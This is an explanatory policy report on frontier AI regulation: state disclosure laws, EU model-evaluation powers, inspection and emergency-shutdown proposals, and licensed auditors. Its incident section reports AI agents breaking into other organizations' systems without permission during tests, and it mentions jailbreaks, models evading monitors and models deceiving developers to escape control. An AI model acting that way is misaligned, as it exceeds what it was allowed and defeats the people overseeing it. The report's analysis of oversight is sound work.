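# Mandatory safety inspections of frontier AI laboratories, and minimum spending on safety

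## What a safety inspection is, and what the law requires of AI laboratories now

In a safety inspection of an AI laboratory, a government, or someone it authorizes, examines the company's premises, records, staff and systems, and the company may not refuse. Governments have long inspected nuclear plants, aircraft factories and slaughterhouses this way, but they have barely begun to inspect the companies that train the most capable AI models. As of early December 2026, the US Congress has passed no law on the matter. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, but all three laws rely mostly on what the companies write about themselves. The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has had the power to examine models directly since August 2026.

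People disagree about what should come next. Some want public inspectors who can stop a model. Others want governments to license private auditors, and still others would leave safety to the companies' own controls and let the courts deal with failures. Another proposal, a safety spending floor, would legally require developers to devote a minimum share of their money, computing power or staff to safety, with inspectors checking that they do.

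### The terms, and an imagined laboratory

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Legislators need a sharper line than that, and they usually draw it by compute, the computing work that AI chips do, counted in arithmetic operations for one training run. The three American states all draw it at 10^26 operations. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that much work. Ten thousand such chips, running without a pause, would need just under four months. (Compute can also mean the chip-hours that a whole company uses, which is the more natural measure when the question is what share of it goes to safety.)

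Take an imagined company, Larkfield, with revenue of $10 billion a year and a new model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train.

An evaluation tests what a particular model can do or tends to do. Larkfield's testers might check whether the new model gives real help to someone planning a biological attack, or whether it gets around the systems that monitor it. A bad result does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Larkfield might delay the release, add safeguards or go ahead anyway.

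In an audit, an outside party checks a company's practices and claims against a stated standard. Say Larkfield has publicly promised not to release a model that fails the biological test until certain safeguards work. The auditor would ask for the test records and the notes of the release decision, and compare them with the promise. If Larkfield broke the promise, the auditor would report that, and the consequences would depend on who reads the report and what they can do about it. A company with a weak standard can pass an audit, because the auditor checks only against that standard.

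Inspectors would have a government's authority, so they would not have to start from Larkfield's promise. They could ask their own questions, interview the engineer who ran the test, read the logs and check how the company secures its computers. Depending on the statute, a bad finding could lead to an order to fix the problem, a fine or a halt.

Under licensing, Larkfield could not train or release the model until an authority gave permission. The authority would withhold permission if its review was unfinished or produced a bad finding. Regulators who license often inspect as well, but a government can do either one alone.

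The US federal government already evaluates frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. If Larkfield had such an agreement, CAISI's testers could warn it of a dangerous capability and suggest fixes, but could not require it to make them.

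### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two leading developers found that their AI agents had got into other organizations' systems without permission. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The largest case came in July. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. It said that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

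The Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches began in the companies' own testing, which outsiders normally cannot see. The public learned of them because the victim, in the Hugging Face case, or the developer, in the Anthropic case, chose to disclose them. By 9 September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters, and by the end of the month the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls. The last of the three governors had signed their state's law on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so nobody drafted the state laws with such cases in mind.

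### The binding law

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
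| What they must show | A safety framework, a report with each new model, summaries of risk from in-house use | As in California, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | The model itself, with access up to the level of an employee |
| To whom | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the auditor; the state emergency agency; the Attorney General | The Commission or experts it appoints |
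| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Not part of Article 92 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Express power to keep a model off the market | None | None | None | Yes, as an urgent interim measure |

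California's law came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, defines catastrophic risk narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or grave crime without meaningful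 human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

Larkfield's revenue makes it a "large frontier developer", so it must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it would treat a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and the risks of using the model inside the company. The legislature set none of the thresholds, so Larkfield could pick lax ones and still comply. Once it publishes the framework, though, the state can sue if it doesn't follow it. Larkfield may change the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

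With each new model, Larkfield publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models in-house. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes, but must keep the originals for five years. SB 53 does not let the agency's officials enter Larkfield's offices, test its models or demand the documents behind a summary.

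In California, reports from employees are the closest substitute for inspecting a laboratory from inside. Under the text in AGORA, staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may give the Attorney General evidence of a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not retaliate. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The protection is real, but this channel covers only what those employees happen to see and decide to report.

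The rules on reporting incidents don't fit the events of 2026 very well. A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers harm that has already happened: a theft of model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a stranger's servers and injures nobody is therefore reportable only if it also deceived its developer in this way or caused losses on the scale of a catastrophe. Some of the summer's incidents may well qualify, but a company's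 lawyers could plausibly argue that they do not. The definitions in New York and Illinois are the same in substance.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Larkfield takes in that much in less than an hour. A developer that trains a model above the compute threshold but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic report with each model and report incidents. However, the penalty clause in all three states covers only large frontier developers.

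As introduced, New York's bill would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version that will apply from January 2027 became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex (2026), a tracker of legislation. Most of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's text, including the list of ten matters, but its reporting arrangements differ. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, receives the reports. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Larkfield would need the office's agreement to report on in-house risk less often than every three months.

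The New York act creates a register of large developers that works a little like licensing, because none of them may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company, its offices, its contact people and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more. But the act gives the office no ground for rejecting a complete statement, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The office's power to make rules may matter more in the long run. It can consider further reporting and publication duties where these would help safety and transparency, including information about what a developer did after an incident. The California and Illinois acts give officials no such general power.

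### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit as a significant step beyond the other two states. In most other respects, the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of its predecessors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

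The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires Larkfield to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after Larkfield first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts on frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Larkfield pays the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. Subject to these conditions, Larkfield chooses the auditor, and the state does not license or approve anyone for this work. California has taken up the question of who may audit in separate measures, SB 813 and AB 1405.

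Larkfield then has to give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The company may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report states whether the company has substantially complied, describes material deviations and recommends improvements. It also assesses internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. An auditor who took that last item seriously would ask whether Larkfield's head of safety had ever managed to delay a release.

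Suppose the auditor finds that Larkfield skipped a test its framework requires. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The Attorney General could then sue for up to $1 million for a first breach of the framework and up to $3 million for each later one. The model stays on sale throughout. State officials may ask for access to the report, but the audit section entitles them only to a redacted version. The drafters evidently expected the state to receive some unredacted copies, because the act elsewhere exempts any it holds from freedom-of-information requests.

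All three states' laws would let a developer meet at least the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. In Illinois, that standard must also include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so a weaker federal reporting rule would not release Larkfield from the audit by this route. Congress could still override the state law.

### The European Commission's powers

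The European rules differ in letting a public authority examine the model itself. This power comes from the EU's AI Act of 2024 and took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. Enforcement normally begins with the Commission asking a provider for information under Article 91. A provider that fails to respond, or gives incomplete or misleading information, faces a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through a programming interface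 or other technical means, including access to source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled in July how much access that means. The Commission may ask for the model weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means to inspect and modify the state of the system while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must meet a deadline and may not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require it to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This last rule would matter a good deal for Larkfield, since a company that can see the evaluators' questions could prepare for the next round.

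The EU's maximum fines are also much higher than California's. Article 101 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield the cap is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing.

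In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including one that keeps a model off the market. There must be both a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a model alarmed evaluators but there was no apparent infringement, the Commission could not order these measures. It is also unclear what an order would require for a model that its developer uses only in-house, which was roughly the situation in the summer's incidents. The regulation gives market release as one example of what the Commission may prevent but does not specify others.

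This is the nearest thing in force to an inspection in the strict sense. A public authority decides what to examine, picks the examiners, and can fine a company that refuses them access. But Article 92 grants access to a model and no right to enter offices or question staff. If Larkfield's weakness were a rushed release meeting or an understaffed security team, evaluators could run the model for weeks without finding it, and the Commission would have to rely on the documents it had requested. The Illinois audit comes closer to examining staff and records, but the company chooses the contractor that carries it out, and the state receives a redacted version of the result. California and New York require disclosure but no examination.

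None of these laws sets a minimum that a company must spend on its own safety work. Apart from penalties and legal costs, the payments that the state laws require are the Illinois auditor's fee and the share of the regulators' running costs that New York and Illinois collect from large developers. A company's own pledge could perhaps create a minimum indirectly. If Larkfield wrote into its framework that a fifth of its compute goes to safety research, the pledge would arguably become one of the "organizational protocols" that the state laws oblige it to follow, and an attorney general could sue if the share fell short. But Larkfield could remove the pledge at any time, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

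## The case for government inspection with power to stop a model

None of the laws described so far gives an American official the right to enter an AI laboratory, test an unreleased model and forbid its use. People who want officials to have that right base their case mostly on the companies' circumstances, and much less on their motives. A developer that takes its time falls behind one that doesn't. Outsiders can't tell which developers are taking their time unless the law gives them access. A company that promises to be careful this year can withdraw the promise next year.

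### Why a careful laboratory might hurry

The argument from competition is easiest to see as a game between two laboratories. Suppose Larkfield has a single rival, Brightwater. Each can be careful with its next model, finishing the safety tests and fixing any problems they reveal before release, or it can be fast and skip some of that work. The numbers below stand for how well each company does overall, with Larkfield's result first.

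| | Brightwater is careful | Brightwater is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Larkfield is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Brightwater is careful, Larkfield gets 3 by being careful too and 4 by hurrying. If Brightwater hurries, Larkfield gets 1 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. Hurrying gets Larkfield one more in either case, so it hurries whatever Brightwater does. Brightwater faces the same payoffs and hurries as well. They end up with 2 each, when both could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen without anyone being reckless, and even if the managers of both companies wish that everybody would slow down.

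If a regulator penalizes speed, with an expected penalty of p, a laboratory that hurries gets 4 − p against a careful rival and 2 − p against a fast one. A careful laboratory gets 3 and 1 in the same cases, so care is the better choice against either rival once p is above 1. Both laboratories then choose care, each gets 3, and neither is penalized.

A company's expected penalty is the chance that the regulator catches it multiplied by what it then loses. Suppose one unit in the table is worth $100 million to Larkfield. California's highest penalty for a single violation, $1 million, could not change Larkfield's decision even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's cap, which is $300 million for Larkfield, would change the decision if the chance of a full fine were above one in three. Inspectors raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine can deter the company. If Larkfield sees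 a one in ten risk that anyone will discover a skipped test, the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter it. If inspectors raise the risk to one in two, any fine above $200 million is enough.

A rich company may decide that a lead over its rivals is worth a fine, but a government that can stop the model can take away the lead itself. The loss from a halt grows with what Larkfield stood to gain by hurrying.

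The game also suggests why developers might ask for rules that bind them. In September, several industry leaders endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown in development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A laboratory that slows down alone drops from 2 to 1, but laboratories that slow down together rise from 2 to 3. (Companies may have less admirable reasons too, and critics charge that such rules protect incumbents.)

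The numbers are only illustrative, and some of the conclusions depend on them. If two hurrying laboratories would probably cause a disaster, so that each gets 0 instead of 2, a laboratory facing a fast rival would do better to be careful. Speed would then not always be the best choice. But a penalty above 1 would still make care always the best choice, so the argument for inspection still holds.

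Repetition is a more serious complication. Laboratories release one model after another, so two of them could agree to be careful, each threatening to hurry from then on if the other breaks the agreement. A laboratory that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it comes out behind unless it values each round at less than half of the one before. In principle, laboratories could therefore restrain each other without a regulator. But Brightwater can respond only to a breach it can detect, and it can't see whether Larkfield skipped an in-house test. The threat also fails if one lead could settle the contest, because a company that believed the next round might be the last would have little reason to honor the agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI,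 and OpenAI expects this to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations.

The hardest case for supporters of inspection is a rival outside the law's reach. If a penalty binds Larkfield but Brightwater operates in another country, Larkfield becomes careful while Brightwater stays fast, and the result changes from 2 each to 1 for Larkfield and 4 for Brightwater. Jefferson Public Radio noted that President Trump wants AI to go faster partly because of competition from China. The strength of this objection depends on how close the foreign rival is. If Brightwater is two years behind, Larkfield has time for some weeks of testing. OpenAI wants the network of national AI safety institutes to develop shared methods that governments could, over time, use to check whether others keep to agreed safeguards. Such checks would extend the penalty's reach, but they require agreements that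 governments have not yet made.

### Checking claims and keeping promises

Outsiders already test models, but the developers set the terms. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that a developer can withdraw from the voluntary federal tests at any time. This may affect how testers behave. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories in order to keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Voluntary access can still reveal a lot. METR has no legal powers, but it was able to count the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. However, companies with something to hide are the most likely to refuse access.

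*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for government examiners to both test models and inspect companies, because each check catches failures that the other misses. Larkfield, for example, promised to hold back a model that fails its biological test. A government tester who repeats the test can find that the model fails and that Larkfield released it anyway. But if Larkfield never ran the test, only someone with access to the company's records can find that out. ARI would therefore have a standing team examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

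Legal access matters most for work that developers keep in-house. ARI argues that the evidence on how far AI now automates AI research is in internal systems that developers have an incentive to keep private. It would require developers to report confidentially every quarter and within four business days of any material change. The reports would have to include figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous research and the share of the output that a human examined.

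A company can also change its own promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The exception applies in exactly the situation where the careful laboratory gets 1 and its rival gets 4. A defender of the change could say that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead, and within the game that is correct. But it also means that a voluntary pledge holds only while keeping it doesn't put the company at much of a disadvantage, and the public would most want it to hold when two companies are nearly level. This case concerns one company and one clause, so it doesn't prove that all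 pledges weaken, but it counts for more because Anthropic has long presented itself as the cautious company.

ARI proposes legal minimum standards for every developer's safety framework. A regulator would review the standards periodically, drawing on what the best developers already do, and would never set them below the previous level. Developers could not quietly abandon a measure once the regulator had adopted it. The drawback is that regulators will sometimes pick a test that turns out to measure little, and that test would then be hard to drop. ARI does allow looser technical standards if advances in safety mean that the public is no worse protected, but someone would have to prove that first.

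### The government already stops models

The federal government has stopped a frontier model without an inspection system. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had played no part in earlier safety evaluations. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions but did not explain its decision or say what had made the model safe. It responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton judged to have similar capabilities.

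In the same month, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes the two interventions together as a de facto licensing scheme.

Supporters of inspection conclude that officials will stop models whatever Congress does, and that a statute would at least require them to base their orders on tests and give reasons. Skeptics can reply that the administration that issued an unexplained order in June would also hold the new powers. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, concedes that this administration or a later one could use authority over releases for purposes other than safety. The risk of misuse therefore depends largely on who may order a stop, what they must show and how soon a judge reviews the order.

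### How the proposals would stop a model

California's proposal is now before a legislature. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend new safety rules, including some from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. According to the Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the main change is that the state would write the baseline standards instead of the companies. Independent bodies would check compliance during training, development and deployment. CalMatters reports that the state would license these bodies, could revoke their licenses, and might assign them to companies so that companies no longer hire their own. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu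 Agency, adds that the bodies would have to give regulators unredacted findings. The Illinois audit guarantees the state only a redacted version.

The report's proposals would also let officials order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Companies would have to report critical incidents, which would be defined more broadly, within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. These changes require legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, whose analysis runs to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

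Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI. OpenAI released its blueprint on 2 June, and by September it was calling for mandatory national rules. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on 10 June, along with an essay by Amodei. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* quotes his argument that the government should be able to "block or deter" a model that presents unacceptable risks. He would limit this power to four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and contrasts it sharply with OpenAI's, under which the evaluator cannot block anything.

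In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but it handles the power to stop a model quite differently.

| | Who is covered | When outsiders examine | Who may stop a model | How the developer can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report | Major developers of advanced models; the governor's summary says all AI companies | Throughout training, development and deployment | State officials, by an order that takes effect at once | Court review, with a temporary injunction possible |
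| Anthropic, June framework | Developers above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Regularly, starting within six months of enactment | A federal agency, either directly or only through a court | Expedited judicial review |
| Anthropic, October draft | Developers of the most powerful models | Periodically | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | By opposing the request in court |
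| OpenAI, June blueprint | The most capable models, for federal testing; large frontier developers, for yearly audits | Before public release, with periodic assessments | Nobody except the developer | No order to contest |
| ARI | Developers that have trained or begun a model of at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year | Continuously, including models in internal use | Named senior federal officials for 72 hours, then a court | Expedited court ruling, then ordinary appeal |
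| Third Way, by Sexton | Any laboratory releasing frontier models in the United States, defined by training volume and capability | Before launch, during development and after release | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | No route set out |

To see the differences, suppose Larkfield is already selling its new model when an outside evaluator concludes that it gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and Larkfield refuses to withdraw it.

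Under California's plan, officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat could order a halt the same day, and the model would stay offline while Larkfield went to court. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger has passed. Federal officials could act as quickly under ARI's blueprint, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they had asked a court to extend it. If they had, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold the order.

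Under Anthropic's October draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge, and Larkfield could keep selling the model in the meantime. Under OpenAI's blueprint, federal testers would have recommended fixes before release, and Larkfield would have had to publish the findings and its response, but it would still have decided whether to sell the model. Under Third Way's plan, a model that failed its review would never have gone on sale.

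The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, comes closer to ARI's approach. Sexton explains that licensed private verifiers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and that the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model by emergency order, even during development. He objects that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand whether a model should be released to the public. A mandatory check before launch would make someone look for dangers, whereas the emergency power works only if someone notices them.

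Inspecting models before release delays them. Developers release new models within months, while the Food and Drug Administration, as Sexton admits, can take years to reach a decision. OpenAI proposes a deadline. If CAISI had not finished its evaluation in time, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from an agency that fails to act, but it also means that if Congress, which controls the agency's funding, provided too little, models could be released before their evaluations were finished.

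OpenAI justifies letting developers make the final decision partly by the need for iterative deployment, in which a company releases systems in steps and learns from each. But the same blueprint says that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. It is hard to see how democratic institutions would decide it if every developer could publish an alarming evaluation and carry on. In terms of the game, publication stops a company only if it harms the company more than the lead benefits it. An embarrassing report might do that much harm to a bank, which relies on its depositors' confidence, but this is much less certain for an AI company whose customers mainly want the most capable model.

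### What officials would have to prove

Anthropic's June framework offers legislators a set of enforcement rules to choose from. The agency could act if the company had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations, if the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. An optional limit would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. Under that limit, if government scientists saw a danger that both Larkfield and its evaluator had missed, they could do nothing unless they could also fault the evaluation.

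The restriction makes it harder for an agency to punish a company it dislikes, because the agency may act only on someone else's finding. Anthropic had particular cause to worry about such punishment after June. But the restriction also gives the decisive judgment to a contractor instead of a public inspector. Elsewhere in the framework, Anthropic writes that a government agency would ideally carry out the evaluations itself and might one day replace private evaluators. The government would then be acting on its own findings, and the restriction would protect companies much less.

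The October draft goes further in protecting developers. It borrows California's thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But Commerce could seek a halt only if such a risk was imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed caused harm on that scale. So after a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, Commerce could not rely on the damage already done and would have to persuade a judge that catastrophic harm was imminent.

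Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft bill does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin thinks the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it also bars all other federal agencies, as well as state legislatures and courts, from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

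Some criticisms of the draft are stronger than others. A court hearing before a halt is a normal protection in American law, and a company that lost its best models for three weeks without an explanation has good reason to want one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim also acknowledges that the draft has better provisions than that bill on security, containment failures and automated research.

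Under the October draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules later. In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. The draft does not meet that test. After several days of criticism, the company said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

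All these designs trade one kind of mistake against another. Inspectors may stop a safe model, which costs the developer revenue and deprives users of something useful, or let a dangerous one run. Officials can lift a mistaken halt after a few days, but no one can recall a released pathogen. This difference supports a short emergency order that takes effect at once and goes quickly to a judge. The case for long or open-ended bans is much weaker, since the harm to the company grows each week and officials have had time to gather proof.

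### Regulating the company or the model

Most of the proposals define what they cover by two measures, the compute behind a model and the money behind a company. These measures reflect a dispute over whether legal duties should attach to the model or the company. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, attached them to the model. The California Legislature described a developer's obligations as concerning a "covered model" and beginning before the company trained it. ARI attaches duties to the company. They fall on a handful of rich developers and continue between releases.

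The case for starting with the company is that many problems come from how it operates rather than from any one model. A weak security team endangers all of a company's models, and the summer's break-ins arose partly from how companies had set up their tests. Models are also hard to count. If Larkfield adjusts its model every week, it has about 50 versions by the end of the year, and a law about models has to specify which of them are new enough to need another inspection. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for this reason. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning along with the original training. A model originally trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would therefore exceed the threshold after another 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

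The case for starting with the model is that a pathogen recipe is equally dangerous no matter whose computer it comes from. A start-up with clever methods might spend $60 million on training, earn very little, and produce a model at 5 × 10^25 operations that matches Larkfield's in biology. ARI's rules would not cover the start-up because it would fall below both the compute and spending thresholds. It would meet the compute threshold in Anthropic's June framework, but would be exempt because its revenue and research budget are too small. A definition based on capability, which Third Way includes, could cover it.

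Capability is in principle a better measure than compute or spending, and both ARI and Anthropic expect the law to move toward it as training gets cheaper. But someone has to test a model to find out what it can do, so an inspector might need to examine a start-up's model to learn whether the law permits the examination. A company knows its compute and spending before training ends, and an inspector can check both against its bills. A workable law could use compute and spending to decide which companies inspectors visit routinely, and require smaller developers to run a short standard test and report a dangerous result.

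Even if the rest of the law applies to the company, an order to stop has to name a model and say which uses it forbids. If officials only took Larkfield's model off the market, the company's engineers could still use it to write code and run experiments. Third Way's central sanction, refusing release, would still allow that use. ARI would let an emergency order cover development and internal use too, because a model can cross a dangerous threshold inside the company before any customer has seen it.

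## The case for licensed private auditors

Officials need to know that a model is dangerous before they can stop it, and private auditors could find this out instead of civil servants. A government could license private organizations to examine the laboratories. It would supervise these organizations and withdraw the license of any that did the work badly. American legislators usually call such a body an independent verification organization. California used the name in a law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, and two members of Congress have based a federal plan on the idea.

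### Why leave the checking to private bodies

The best argument for private auditors is speed. A laboratory may change its model every week, while an agency that wants to change a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, collect comments and be ready to defend the result in court. A private auditor that learns of a new jailbreak can add it to its tests the next day.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he thinks whoever checks AI companies will need advanced AI to keep up with them. He also doubts that Congress would pay for the work, citing the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. The bureau's mission has often had bipartisan support, but it is still underfunded and relies on outdated computer systems. A private body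 could fund itself through fees and philanthropy.

Low government pay is a weaker argument for private auditors than it seems, because a government willing to spend the money can evidently hire experts. The argument is that auditors have to recruit from the same small group of engineers as the laboratories, and civil-service salaries are low by comparison. In January 2026 METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Ball doesn't count hiring among the problems unique to government, since by most accounts both the British and American institutes recruited able people. CAISI, the American institute, has far fewer resources than its British counterpart, which supports Ball's point about funding more than a point about talent.

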